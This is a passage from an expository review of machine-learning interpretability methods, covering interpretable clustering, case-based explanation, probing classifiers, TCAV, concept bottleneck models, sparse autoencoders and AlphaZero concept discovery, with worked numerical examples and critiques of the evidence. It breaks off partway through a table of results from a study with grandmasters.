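A prototype shows what is typical of a cluster, but not necessarily how the cluster differs from the others. For example, most patients in an autism clinic have some developmental delay, so a doctor looking for subtypes learns little from seeing it at the top of every cluster's list of common diagnoses. *Mind the Gap* (Kim, Shah and Doshi-Velez, 2015) presents a clustering model designed to find the differences.

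The model first combines features, each of which is either present or absent in a case. It joins some with "or", so that the combined feature is present if a case has at least one of them. It joins others with "and", on the assumption that they will be all present or all absent. Each original feature can belong to only one combination. Kim and colleagues restricted the model to these two words because people find them easy to read.

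The model then selects the combined features that separate the clusters. Let $\beta_{gk}$ be the probability that a case in cluster $k$ has the combined feature $g$. If the feature is important, the model expects $\beta_{gk}$ to be either high or low in every cluster:

$$\beta_{gk} \sim \begin{cases} \text{a high range or a low range} & \text{if } g \text{ is important} \\ \text{a single range} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

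Suppose a symptom occurs in 10%, 15% and 90% of the patients in three clusters. The gap between 15% and 90% is wide, so the symptom clearly belongs to the third cluster. A symptom with rates of 20%, 50% and 80% also varies a lot, but a doctor couldn't easily say which clusters have it. A method that selects features only by how much they vary might choose both symptoms. Kim and colleagues looked for gaps because experts in several fields had said they were often interested in clear separation.

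To fit the model, the algorithm starts with each feature on its own and tries merging features. It keeps the merges that improve the fit, re-estimates the clusters and the important features, and then tries more merges.

### Full and minimal lists of differences

Kim and colleagues illustrate the result with 400 cartoon faces, which fall into winter, student and holiday clusters. Winter faces usually have a scarf and earmuffs, student faces a pencil and silly glasses, and holiday faces sunglasses and a hat. The model found four distinguishing features: "hat or sunglasses", "earmuffs or scarf or smile", silly glasses, and pencils. It left out face colour, which doesn't differ between the clusters.

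A short list of features is enough for sorting new faces. A face with a hat or sunglasses probably belongs to the holiday cluster, and one with earmuffs or a scarf probably belongs to the winter cluster. The rest are students. This list is efficient for sorting, but a reader wouldn't learn from it that students have pencils and silly glasses. Many feature-selection methods look for a minimal list because it reduces the number of measurements needed for each new case. A researcher looking for ideas wants the full list, since any of the differences might be the interesting one.

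The same problem arises when people interpret a supervised model. Developers often train models to use as few inputs as possible. If two symptoms usually occur together, such a model may use only one, because it can predict just as well without the other. A doctor would be wrong to conclude that the omitted symptom is unrelated to the disease, and it might be the one she could treat.

On real data, the model reduced 147 ingredients in 56 recipes to three combined features. One was a set of savoury ingredients, including oil, garlic and shallots, that are common in pasta and chili but not in punch or brownies. In the records of 184 patients with autism spectrum disorder, the model reduced 58 fairly common diagnoses to nine combined features. Several of these resembled patterns from an earlier medical study, such as epilepsy occurring with cerebral palsy. This agreement is reassuring, but it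 also means that those combinations gave doctors little new information.

Three experts then took part in a pilot study with the autism data. The researchers divided the diagnoses into three sets of about 20 and gave each expert one set as a spreadsheet, one as clusters from k-means, a standard method, and one as clusters from the new model. The experts had to summarise each set in two or three sentences. All three said the spreadsheet was impossible to summarise in five minutes. One preferred the new model outright, one found it easier for making up a narrative but was satisfied with both kinds of cluster, and one worried that "it may lose some information".

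The study is too small to show that anyone learns from the model. Summaries based on the two kinds of cluster were similar, though those from the new model were slightly more compact. The researchers do not report checking whether either kind of summary was accurate, which matters because a display that makes it easier to tell a story about patients also makes it easier to tell a wrong one. The study also can't separate the effect of combining features from that of selecting them, which Kim and colleagues say future experiments should do.

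### Similar cases from a trained model

Typical cases can also explain a supervised model if the model determines which cases count as similar. *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods* (Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues, 1999) describes a way to do this for neural networks and decision trees, intended for use in medicine. The method uses the trained model to measure the distance between a new case and each training case, then shows the closest training cases.

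For a neural network, let $h(x)$ be the list of activations in one internal layer for the new case $x$, and $h(x_i)$ the same list for the training case $x_i$. The distance between the two cases is

$$d(x, x_i) = \lVert h(x) - h(x_i) \rVert$$

Similarity in this sense can differ greatly from similarity in the inputs. Suppose a tiny network uses two facts about a patient, inflammation and height, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Its internal layer multiplies inflammation by 3 and height by 0.1, because inflammation matters much more for the disease. The new patient scores 6 for inflammation and 5 for height.

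| Earlier patient | Inflammation | Height | Distance in the inputs | Distance in the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 9 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Second | 7 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

The second patient looks more similar on paper, but the network treats the first as a much closer match. Showing the first patient to a doctor therefore tells her that the network treats that patient and hers as nearly alike, which isn't in the output. The first patient's outcome, also missing from the output, may help her with the case.

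This depends on the network having learned a sensible measure of similarity. If it relies on a hospital's stamp in the corner of a scan, the nearest cases may be other patients from that hospital. A doctor who notices this has found a fault in the model, but one who doesn't may take those patients' outcomes as evidence about her own patient.

The outcomes of similar cases can also look more convincing than they should. A large network may fit its training cases almost perfectly, so the training cases closest to a new one will often have the same label the network gives it. Ten matching outcomes may then give the doctor little information beyond the output. Similar cases drawn from patients held back from training would provide a fairer check.

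Even a good match may leave her wondering why the program chose it. Cunningham and Nugent (2009) point out in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* that simply showing the nearest case has shortcomings, partly because the user may not see how it is relevant. Marking the important features, as the Bayesian Case Model does, may help, but the recipe experiment didn't include these marks.

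Examples have helped less with supervised models than with recipes. In the hotel-review experiment, similar reviews raised accuracy by only one point more than random highlights did. Haag's meta-analysis found no clear advantage for examples over other types of explanation. One likely reason is that participants sorting recipes could recognise a dish from its ingredients, while someone shown two similar hotel reviews still has to work out what they have in common with the new one and whether that similarity has anything to do with honesty.

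### Tables, trees and rules

A developer can also explain a model by writing out the conditions under which it returns each output. The same conditions can be written in several formats. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared four formats to find which one people use best. It is the other work that Lipton cites on models that assist decision-makers. A lender's decision to refuse a loan illustrates each format here.

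| Format | How it presents the decision |
|---|---|
| Decision table | Lists the combinations of income and debt, with the decision for each |
| Binary decision tree | Asks whether income is below \$20,000, and if so, whether debt is above \$5,000 |
| Propositional rule | Refuse if income is below \$20,000 and debt is above \$5,000 |
| Oblique rule | Refuse if debt is more than a quarter of income |

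The first three can express the same policy. An oblique rule combines several inputs in one calculation, so it can be shorter, but the reader has to do arithmetic.

Participants solved problems using models in these formats, and the researchers measured their accuracy, speed and confidence. Participants were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables, which they also voted the easiest to use. Two formats can therefore contain the same information and still differ in how much of it people can use, as the theory of usable information would predict.

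The experiment supports using tables to show people what a model does, but it does not show that tables help them judge whether the model is right, because a person could apply a bad lending policy as accurately as a good one. The advantage may also be limited to fairly small models. A policy based on ten yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 possible combinations, and the table will be too large to read unless the developer can merge most of them.

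## Testing which human concepts a model has learned

A lender's policy is easy to write as a table because readers already understand its inputs, income and debt. An image classifier's inputs are the brightness values of pixels, and a table of those would not tell a doctor whether the model uses the same signs of disease as she does. To find out, researchers pick a property that people recognise, such as stripes or a damaged blood vessel, and test whether anything in the model's activations matches it.

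### Probes

The standard tool is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property of the input. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the use of probes on models of language. Suppose a model classifies texts as positive or negative, and a researcher wants to know whether it has learned anything about grammar. She takes sentences in which people have labeled each word as a noun, verb and so on, runs them through the unchanged model, and records the activations in one layer. She then trains the probe to predict the grammatical labels from the activations alone, and scores it on new sentences.

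If the probe does well, the activations contain information about grammar that this kind of classifier can extract. This is usable information in the sense defined earlier, where the form of the probe limits what the observer can do. But training the probe doesn't involve the model's output, so the result doesn't show whether grammar affects that output.

### Concept vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presented testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method that connects the concept to the output.

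Suppose an analyst wants to know whether an image model's score for "zebra" depends on stripes. She collects photos of striped things and a set of random photos. Neither set has to come from the model's training data. (In one of the tests by Kim and colleagues, 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough.) She runs both sets through the model, records the activations in one layer, and fits a linear classifier that separates the striped photos from the random ones with a flat boundary. The concept vector $v$ is the arrow of length 1 that is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the striped side.

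She then takes all the images labelled "zebra" and calculates how the zebra score would change if each image's activations moved a tiny distance along $v$. Let $h(x)$ be the activations for image $x$, and let $g_k$ be the part of the model that turns them into a score for class $k$. The sensitivity of the score to the concept is the derivative of $g_k$ in the direction $v$:

$$S(x) = \nabla g_k\big(h(x)\big) \cdot v$$

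The gradient $\nabla g_k$ lists how fast the score rises with each activation. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which $S(x)$ is positive.

Take a layer with only two activations, a concept vector of $(0.6, 0.8)$ and five zebra images.

| Image | Gradient | Sensitivity to stripes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.8 |
| 3 | (1, −1) | 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 |
| 4 | (−1, 1) | −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2 |
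| 5 | (2, −1) | 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 |

Four of the five values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. The score depends only on the signs of the values, and it would still be 0.8 if the positive values were a thousand times smaller. It therefore doesn't mean that stripes account for 80% of the prediction. Kim and colleagues note that an analyst could use a measure that takes size into account.

Any collection of photos produces a vector, even if the photos have nothing in common. In this example, a vector pointing in a random direction has about an 18% chance of scoring 0.8, so a single high score is poor evidence. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, using new random photos each time. They keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. This test removed some misleading results, such as high scores for "dotted" on zebras in one layer.

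With 500 repetitions, though, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of 0.53 will pass, although the concept raises the class score for barely more than half the images. The concept photos also stay the same in every repetition, so a meaningless set could consistently score above or below 0.5. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a test that handles this better by comparing the concept's scores with those of random concepts, whose example photos are chosen at random.

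### What the method finds, and what people can see without it

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers. Some results were unsurprising, such as the importance of red for fire engines. Others would interest an auditor, such as the finding that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", even though neither classifier had a label for gender.

To check TCAV against a known answer, the researchers trained four networks on photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed on each photo. The captions were always right for one network, while for the others some or all of the captions were random words. Each network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. To find out which, they tested the networks on photos without captions, where a network that relied on captions would do badly. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. For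 cabs, every network relied mainly on the picture. For cucumbers, the networks trained with less reliable captions relied more on the picture, and the picture's TCAV score was higher too.

Fifty people recruited online then tried to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more to a network, using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the output. Each person judged one network, trained with captions that were either always right or always random. In each of six tasks, they saw four photos with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Their ratings correctly identified which mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. People were very confident about a similar share of their right and wrong answers.

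This is good evidence against using those saliency maps to learn what a network relies on, but it doesn't show that people do better with TCAV, because Kim and colleagues describe no group that saw TCAV scores. Yeh and colleagues state in their later review that people with TCAV scores were almost always right, but the original account doesn't report this. Such a group would also have had an easy task, since the scores for "picture" and "caption" would have given them the answer directly.

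### What a doctor could learn

Kim and colleagues also examined a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). Doctors base their grades on signs such as tiny aneurysms and scars from laser treatment. The researchers tested whether the model's grades depended on the same signs.

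For grade 4, the TCAV scores were high for the relevant signs and low for an irrelevant one. For grade 1 (mild disease), the model was also sensitive to a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2. The model often graded mild cases as moderate, and the doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell it to give this sign less weight for grade 1.

The output for a patient is only a grade. A doctor who compared many outputs with the true grades could find that the model grades mild cases too high, but she wouldn't know why. The concept scores suggest a reason that she can look for in the photograph. If she would grade a case as mild but the model grades it as moderate, and the eye has a few aneurysms of this type, she has some grounds for keeping her own grade.

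That explanation needs checking, however. A high TCAV score for grade 1 means that more of this sign would raise the model's score for grade 1, which by itself makes a correct grade more likely. The sign explains the mistakes only if it raises the score for grade 2 even more, and Kim and colleagues don't report that comparison.

The TCAV score is information about the model. It is the same for every patient with a given grade, so a doctor can't tell from it whether the model is wrong about a particular patient. To connect the score to that patient, the doctor has to look at the eye, much as the doctor in the mishandled-sample example had to know about the samples. The evidence that the scores help doctors is one expert's comment. Kim and colleagues did not measure whether doctors graded more accurately with them.

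Developers can act on this kind of information more directly. *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2021) presents a system for finding concepts that coincide with a model's mistakes. A user browses small patches of images, marks some that share a property, such as shadow on a road, and corrects the program as it searches for more. The user can then see the concept's TCAV scores and how the model performs where the concept appears. The models consistently improved when the training data was changed to address the concepts that hurt performance. This shows that the concepts contained useful information, but not that developers would have missed it without the system.

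### Whether the probe or the model has learned the concept

A flexible probe can learn a task by itself, using the activations only to identify each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. In their main example, a probe sorts words into 45 grammatical categories using activations from ELMo, a language model released in 2018. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random category that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These categories had nothing to do with grammar, so a probe could succeed only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

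| Probe | Real categories | Random categories | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the largest did nearly as well on meaningless labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of what ELMo learned. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second.

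Other researchers agree that probes need a baseline but dispute this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) notes that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, whereas in the control task it always has the same category. This makes the control unlike real language, and a pure memoriser is the best model for it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe with 74.5% accuracy on random categories, less than 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite. The measure is based on the assumption that activations can't contain the answers to a random task, but they can contain each word's identity, which is enough for a probe to look up the word's random label.

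Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to the shortcut that worries them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer when transplanted. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on the ranking scale used earlier, where guessing scores 0.5. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for looking inside models, treats high selectivity as a sign that the model genuinely encodes the property. Given the disputes, treating low selectivity as a warning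 is safer than treating high selectivity as proof.

### Whether the model uses what it encodes

A model may not use information even when its activations contain it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained some networks only on past-tense sentence pairs, so tense could not help with the task, and others on the same number of ordinary pairs.

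A probe distinguished present from past tense with 82.8% accuracy in one type of network trained on past-tense pairs, and with 82.9% accuracy when the network was trained on ordinary pairs. Much of the tense information came from the ready-made word representations the networks started with. In a related comparison, starting with random numbers instead lowered the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%, where guessing would give 50%. A doctor who learns that a probe can detect a patient's age in a model's representation of a scan therefore can't conclude that age affects the model's diagnosis.

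Researchers can respond to this objection by changing the activations and seeing what happens to the output. To remove a concept with the unit vector $v$, they subtract the part of the activations that points along it:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

With $h = (3, 1)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, the part of $h$ along $v$ has length 2.6, and removing it leaves $(1.44, -1.08)$. A probe that reads only the direction $v$ now finds nothing. If the model's outputs stay as accurate as before, it probably didn't need that information. Belinkov reports mixed results from such work. In one study, repeatedly removing grammatical properties that probes could easily detect did not always harm a language model much. In another, researchers used a probe to adjust the activations, and the model got better at matching verbs to their subjects.

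TCAV also answers part of the objection, because its derivative passes through the model's own calculations. If the class score doesn't depend on the direction $v$, the derivative is zero. But $v$ may not isolate the intended concept. If most of the striped photos show shirts, the vector will partly represent clothing. To check for this, Kim and colleagues sorted images by how closely their activations matched a concept vector. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", pinstripes came first, presumably because the example photos of CEOs showed businessmen in suits.

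### How much depends on the examples

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained the same scene-recognition model twice, each time using a different collection of labelled images. One method they tested fits a weighted list of concepts to the model's predictions. It explained the scene "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with the first collection, and by plaything and road with the second.

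They also compared each concept's TCAV vectors from the two collections, for 32 concepts, using the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average was only about 0.08, not far above what random vectors would give in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Yet each vector detected its concept well within its own collection, with average scores of 92 and 88, where guessing gives 50. Many different vectors can apparently detect the same concept, so a classifier's accuracy doesn't show that its vector is the right one for measuring the model's sensitivity.

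In the zebra example, replacing $(0.6, 0.8)$ with the perpendicular vector $(0.8, -0.6)$ lowers the TCAV score from 0.8 to 0.6 and reverses the results for three of the five images. Repeating the test with new random photos, as Kim and colleagues do, won't reveal this problem because the concept photos stay the same.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest part of the cause. Dogs appear in 12% of the images in one collection and 0.5% in the other, so the examples come with different surroundings. They recommend choosing images that resemble the model's training data, which for a medical model would mean similar patients and equipment. This is sensible, but it limits the promise that people can use TCAV to test any concept they like with whatever pictures they find.

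They also object that the concepts are often harder for a model to learn than the class they are supposed to explain. Toilet, shower and bathtub were all harder to learn than "bathroom", for example, so it is doubtful that the model first recognises the fittings and then infers the room from them.

A concept also may not correspond to a single direction. For example, it may be present only when exactly one of two activations is high, like the illness in the earlier example that a doctor couldn't detect by adding up points. A linear test would miss such a concept, so a failed linear test is weak evidence that the model hasn't learned the concept. A more flexible probe could find it, but could also memorise more of its training examples.

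Concepts can also pass every test and still leave out most of what the model does. Yeh and colleagues describe a completeness score for a whole set of concepts:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy using only the concepts} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}{\text{accuracy of the model} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}$$

If a model is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 50% of the time, and predictions from a set of concepts alone can reach 80% accuracy, the set is 75% complete because it recovers 30 of the model's 40 percentage points above guessing. Completeness can also depend on how concepts combine. If a model's answer depends on whether an odd number of features are present, the full list of features is 100% complete, but leaving out any one of them reduces completeness to zero. Scoring concepts one at a time would not reveal that all of them are needed.

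### Whether people can use the concepts

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested concept explanations on 125 people recruited online. With eight concepts to look for, participants recognised an average of 72% of them in each image. With 32, this fell to 57%. Most participants wanted explanations with no more than 32 concepts, while existing methods may use hundreds.

Participants also tried to predict the model's output. They were right 64.8% of the time with explanations that used eight concepts, and 60.0% with explanations based on example images. Individual results varied widely, and Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that concepts offered little or no advantage. Because the task tested what people learned about the model, it does not show whether they would have judged the scenes better.

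### Models that let a person correct a concept

TCAV looks for concepts in a model that has already been trained. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) instead proposes building named concepts into the model. One part estimates the concepts from the input, and another calculates the output from those estimates alone. Developers need training cases labeled with the concepts as well as the outcome.

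Suppose a model of this kind grades arthritis in a knee X-ray from two concepts, bone spurs and a narrowed joint, each scored from 0 to 1. It calculates severity as the spur score plus twice the narrowing score. The model estimates 0.2 for spurs and 0.9 for narrowing, which gives a severity of 2.0. A doctor who sees an obvious spur changes the spur score to 1, and the severity rises to 2.8. If she refers patients with a severity above 2.5, she now refers this patient because of her correction.

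A bottleneck model might have helped the radiologists who did poorly at combining a model's probability with what they knew. The doctor can enter a fact at the relevant step, and the model then calculates how much it should change the result. But she can enter only facts that match one of the model's named concepts, and a patient's persistent cough, for instance, may not match any.

The design also assumes that each concept value means what its name suggests. This can fail through leakage, where a value also carries information about something else. Suppose that patients from a specialist clinic tend to have worse arthritis, and that the model can recognise the clinic's X-rays. It might learn to report 0.21 for spurs on those X-rays and 0.20 on others, and to give a higher severity when the value is 0.21. To the doctor, both numbers mean that there is probably no spur. If she changes the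 value to 1, she also removes the information about the clinic, so the severity may change for a reason unrelated to spurs.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al., 2021) showed that concept values can carry information beyond the named concepts, a problem called leakage, and that the natural remedies don't fully prevent it. Rounding each value to yes or no leaves less room for leakage but discards the model's uncertainty about the concept. If the named concepts don't cover everything relevant to the outcome, a model without leakage may also be less accurate.

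Another reason for caution is that concepts can be hard to learn. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that in a bird photo dataset often used for these models, features of the birds were harder to learn than the species. This doesn't prove leakage, because a model can combine many uncertain features into a confident answer. But a person who checks the features one by one may find many of them wrong even when the species is right.

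### Finding candidate concepts without naming them first

All these methods need someone to name the concept beforehand. Belinkov warns that this can bias the conclusions, because researchers test only the properties they already expect to matter. A sparse autoencoder finds candidate concepts first, and people name them afterwards.

It is a small neural network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of features, using only a few at a time. In a common version, it calculates how active each feature is, then uses those values to rebuild the activations:

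$$c = \max(0,\ W_1 h + b_1), \qquad \hat{h} = W_2\, c + b_2$$

Here $h$ is the original list of activations, $c$ lists how active each feature is, and $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ and the constants $b_1$ and $b_2$ to make this quantity small:

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j c_j$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity, which leaves most features at zero for any given input. There are usually many more features than activations, so the network can dedicate a feature to something rare.

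Suppose the activations are $(1.2, 1.6)$, and the autoencoder has features pointing in the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. It could rebuild the activations from the first two features, with a total activity of 2.8, or from the third alone, with an activity of 2. Training favours using the third alone because the total activity is lower. An analyst then looks at the inputs on which the third feature is most active. If they are all insults, she might call the feature "insults". The name is her interpretation of the examples, and she still has to check that the feature responds to insults in general and affects the output.

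Some features may represent concepts people have no word for, and researchers also use features to suggest hypotheses about the data. Both uses would be easier to trust if repeated training produced the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random numbers from which training starts. Only 30% of the features were shared between runs for an autoencoder with about 131,000 features, trained on part of the language model Llama 3 8B. The overlap depended on the type of autoencoder.

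They suggest treating the features as a useful way to break up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses. The list can change from run to run and still contain useful features. But if an auditor finds no feature for toxic language, she can't conclude that the model has learned nothing about it, because another run might have produced one.

### An audit as a decision

In their work on the value of explanations, Guo and colleagues tested whether such features help a judge make a decision. They trained two language models, one on toxic comments from a public dataset and one on comments that weren't toxic. For each test comment, they picked one of the models at random to continue it. The judge saw the comment and the continuation, and had to decide whether the model had been trained on toxic comments.

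In some conditions, the judge also saw descriptions of the most important features from a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features. The researchers compared accuracy with and without the descriptions.

| Features shown | Change in share of correct answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

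An ideal reasoner gained nothing more after the first three features, which provided nearly all the information available for the decision. The judge kept improving up to five features but was still well short of what was possible. Guo and colleagues suggest that training might help decision-makers use the features better.

The judge, however, was a language model, Qwen3-14B, which also wrote the feature descriptions. A person might misread a description that makes sense to the model that wrote it, or might notice something in the continuation that the model misses. The instructions also differed, because only the prompt with features described Qwen3-14B as a security analyst. This can't easily explain why accuracy rose as the number of features went from one to five, since the wording stayed the same, but it could explain part of the difference between having features and having none.

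The judge in an audit is trying to learn about the model itself, whereas the medical decisions were about a patient. As noted earlier, an ideal reasoner learns nothing about a patient from looking inside a model that isn't already in the scan. But two models can write the same harmless continuation while their activations differ, so even an ideal reasoner who has read the comment and the continuation could learn something from looking inside. Guo and colleagues' benchmark leaves out this possibility because it treats every explanation as something computed from the input and output. Explanations may therefore be able to help more in audits than their framework allows, although a test with human auditors would still have to show that people can use them.

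## Finding concepts that people lack and teaching them

A doctor can ask whether a model uses aneurysms because she already knows what an aneurysm is. But a model that does a task better than any expert may have learned concepts that experts lack, and experts could learn the most from those. Board games are a good place to look for such concepts, because programs have beaten the best players for years and researchers can measure how good a move is.

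AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure then uses the network to explore possible continuations before choosing a move. AlphaZero's output is this recommended move, although AlphaZero isn't a supervised model in the usual sense, since no one labelled the positions for it.

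The best move in any chess position follows from the rules, so the ideal reasoner of the earlier sections would learn nothing from AlphaZero. Grandmasters can't work out everything that follows from the rules, so whatever they gain from AlphaZero is usable information, the result of a huge amount of computation in a form that a person can apply.

### Knowledge as overlapping sets

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, set out to find concepts in AlphaZero that people lack and teach them to top players. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), represents what people know, $H$, and what the machine has learned, $M$, as overlapping circles. Most interpretability research looks at the overlap. For example, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess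 knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's activations. Schut and colleagues wanted the part of $M$ outside $H$, written $M - H$.

Their standard example comes from Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory. In 2016, DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators, and players still discuss it.

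The concepts that Schut and colleagues found mostly combine familiar ideas in ways that break the usual principles of good play, so a grandmaster may know every idea and still miss the combination. The circles don't show this because they represent knowledge as a collection of separate items, each either known or unknown. A program can also play better than people simply because it calculates further ahead, which nobody can teach a person to do. Schut and colleagues set this source of strength aside, though it may be hard to separate from the rest in practice.

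### Searching the network for candidates

Schut and colleagues began their search for concepts with positions from AlphaZero's own games, keeping those where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. (On the Elo scale of playing strength, a 75-point lead means an expected score of about 61%.) The ideas that decide these positions are presumably ones AlphaZero learned late in training.

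For each position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero chooses and others that it rejects. The method assumes that some concept explains the choice, and that the concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, as in TCAV. TCAV finds its direction from example pictures selected by a person. Here nobody knows the concept in advance, so the method uses the choice between lines of play instead of examples.

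Let $z_t^{+}$ be the activations in one layer after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^{-}$ the activations at the same point in a rejected line. The method looks for the vector $v$ that solves

$$\min_{v}\ \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ \ge\ v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every } t$$

The constraints require the concept to be at least as present in the preferred line as in the rejected one at every step. $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$, and keeping it small tends to set most of them to zero, so the concept depends on only a few activations. The problem is convex, so a standard algorithm can find the best solution without getting stuck at one that is only better than its neighbours. As written, a vector of zeros would satisfy every constraint, so in practice the program needs a further condition to exclude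 it, such as a minimum difference.

Suppose a layer has two activations, with values $(3, 1)$ and then $(4, 2)$ in the preferred line, and $(1, 2)$ and then $(2, 2)$ in the rejected one. If the dot product with $v$ must be at least 1 higher in the preferred line at each step, the smallest solution is $v = (0.5, 0)$, which separates the lines using only the first activation.

Schut and colleagues add more constraints from rejected lines that branch off later, so the vector is less likely to reflect a chance feature of one comparison. They also reverse the inequality to find concepts that a plan avoids, such as losing a piece.

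To decide which layers to search, the researchers recorded the activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games, then counted the independent directions that each set covered. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. In another layer, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. The researchers take this as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games don't. This evidence is fairly indirect, because an extra direction in the activations might not be an idea anyone could use.

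### Filtering for concepts that are teachable and new

Most of the vectors are useless for teaching because they apply only to the position they came from or represent ideas that people already know. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether another network could learn each concept from examples.

The researchers call the examples prototypes, which are positions where the vector $v$ also scores AlphaZero's preferred line above a rejected one at every step. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during training, that could play but chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the concept's prototypes. The researchers trained it to copy the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

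Any lessons from a stronger player might improve a weaker one, so the researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students trained on prototypes improved much more than these students, but they also improved more when tested on random positions. The prototypes may have been better training material in general, perhaps because they came from difficult positions. If so, the improvement isn't good evidence that the students learned a particular concept.

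The second filter tests for novelty. The researchers found the main directions in which activations vary across human games, and the same for AlphaZero's games. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from each set of directions:

$$\text{novelty} = \text{error using human games} - \text{error using AlphaZero's games}$$

For example, suppose the concept is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the main direction in human games is $(1, 0)$, and the main direction in AlphaZero's games is $(0, 1)$. Rebuilding the concept from the human direction leaves a squared error of 0.64, and rebuilding it from AlphaZero's direction leaves 0.36, so the novelty is $0.64 - 0.36 = 0.28$. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its novelty was positive however many directions they used. That removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

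This measures novelty relative to how AlphaZero's network represents grandmasters' games. A player may understand an idea that rarely comes up in games, or one she rejects as too risky against a human opponent. Learning whether the concepts were new to anyone therefore required input from the grandmasters.

### The study with four grandmasters

According to the journal article, the four participants were current or former world champions, and each worked on three or four concepts. In the first phase, they tried to solve four puzzles per concept without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's move and the continuation it had calculated. In the third, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third phases and never told the players which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct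 if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
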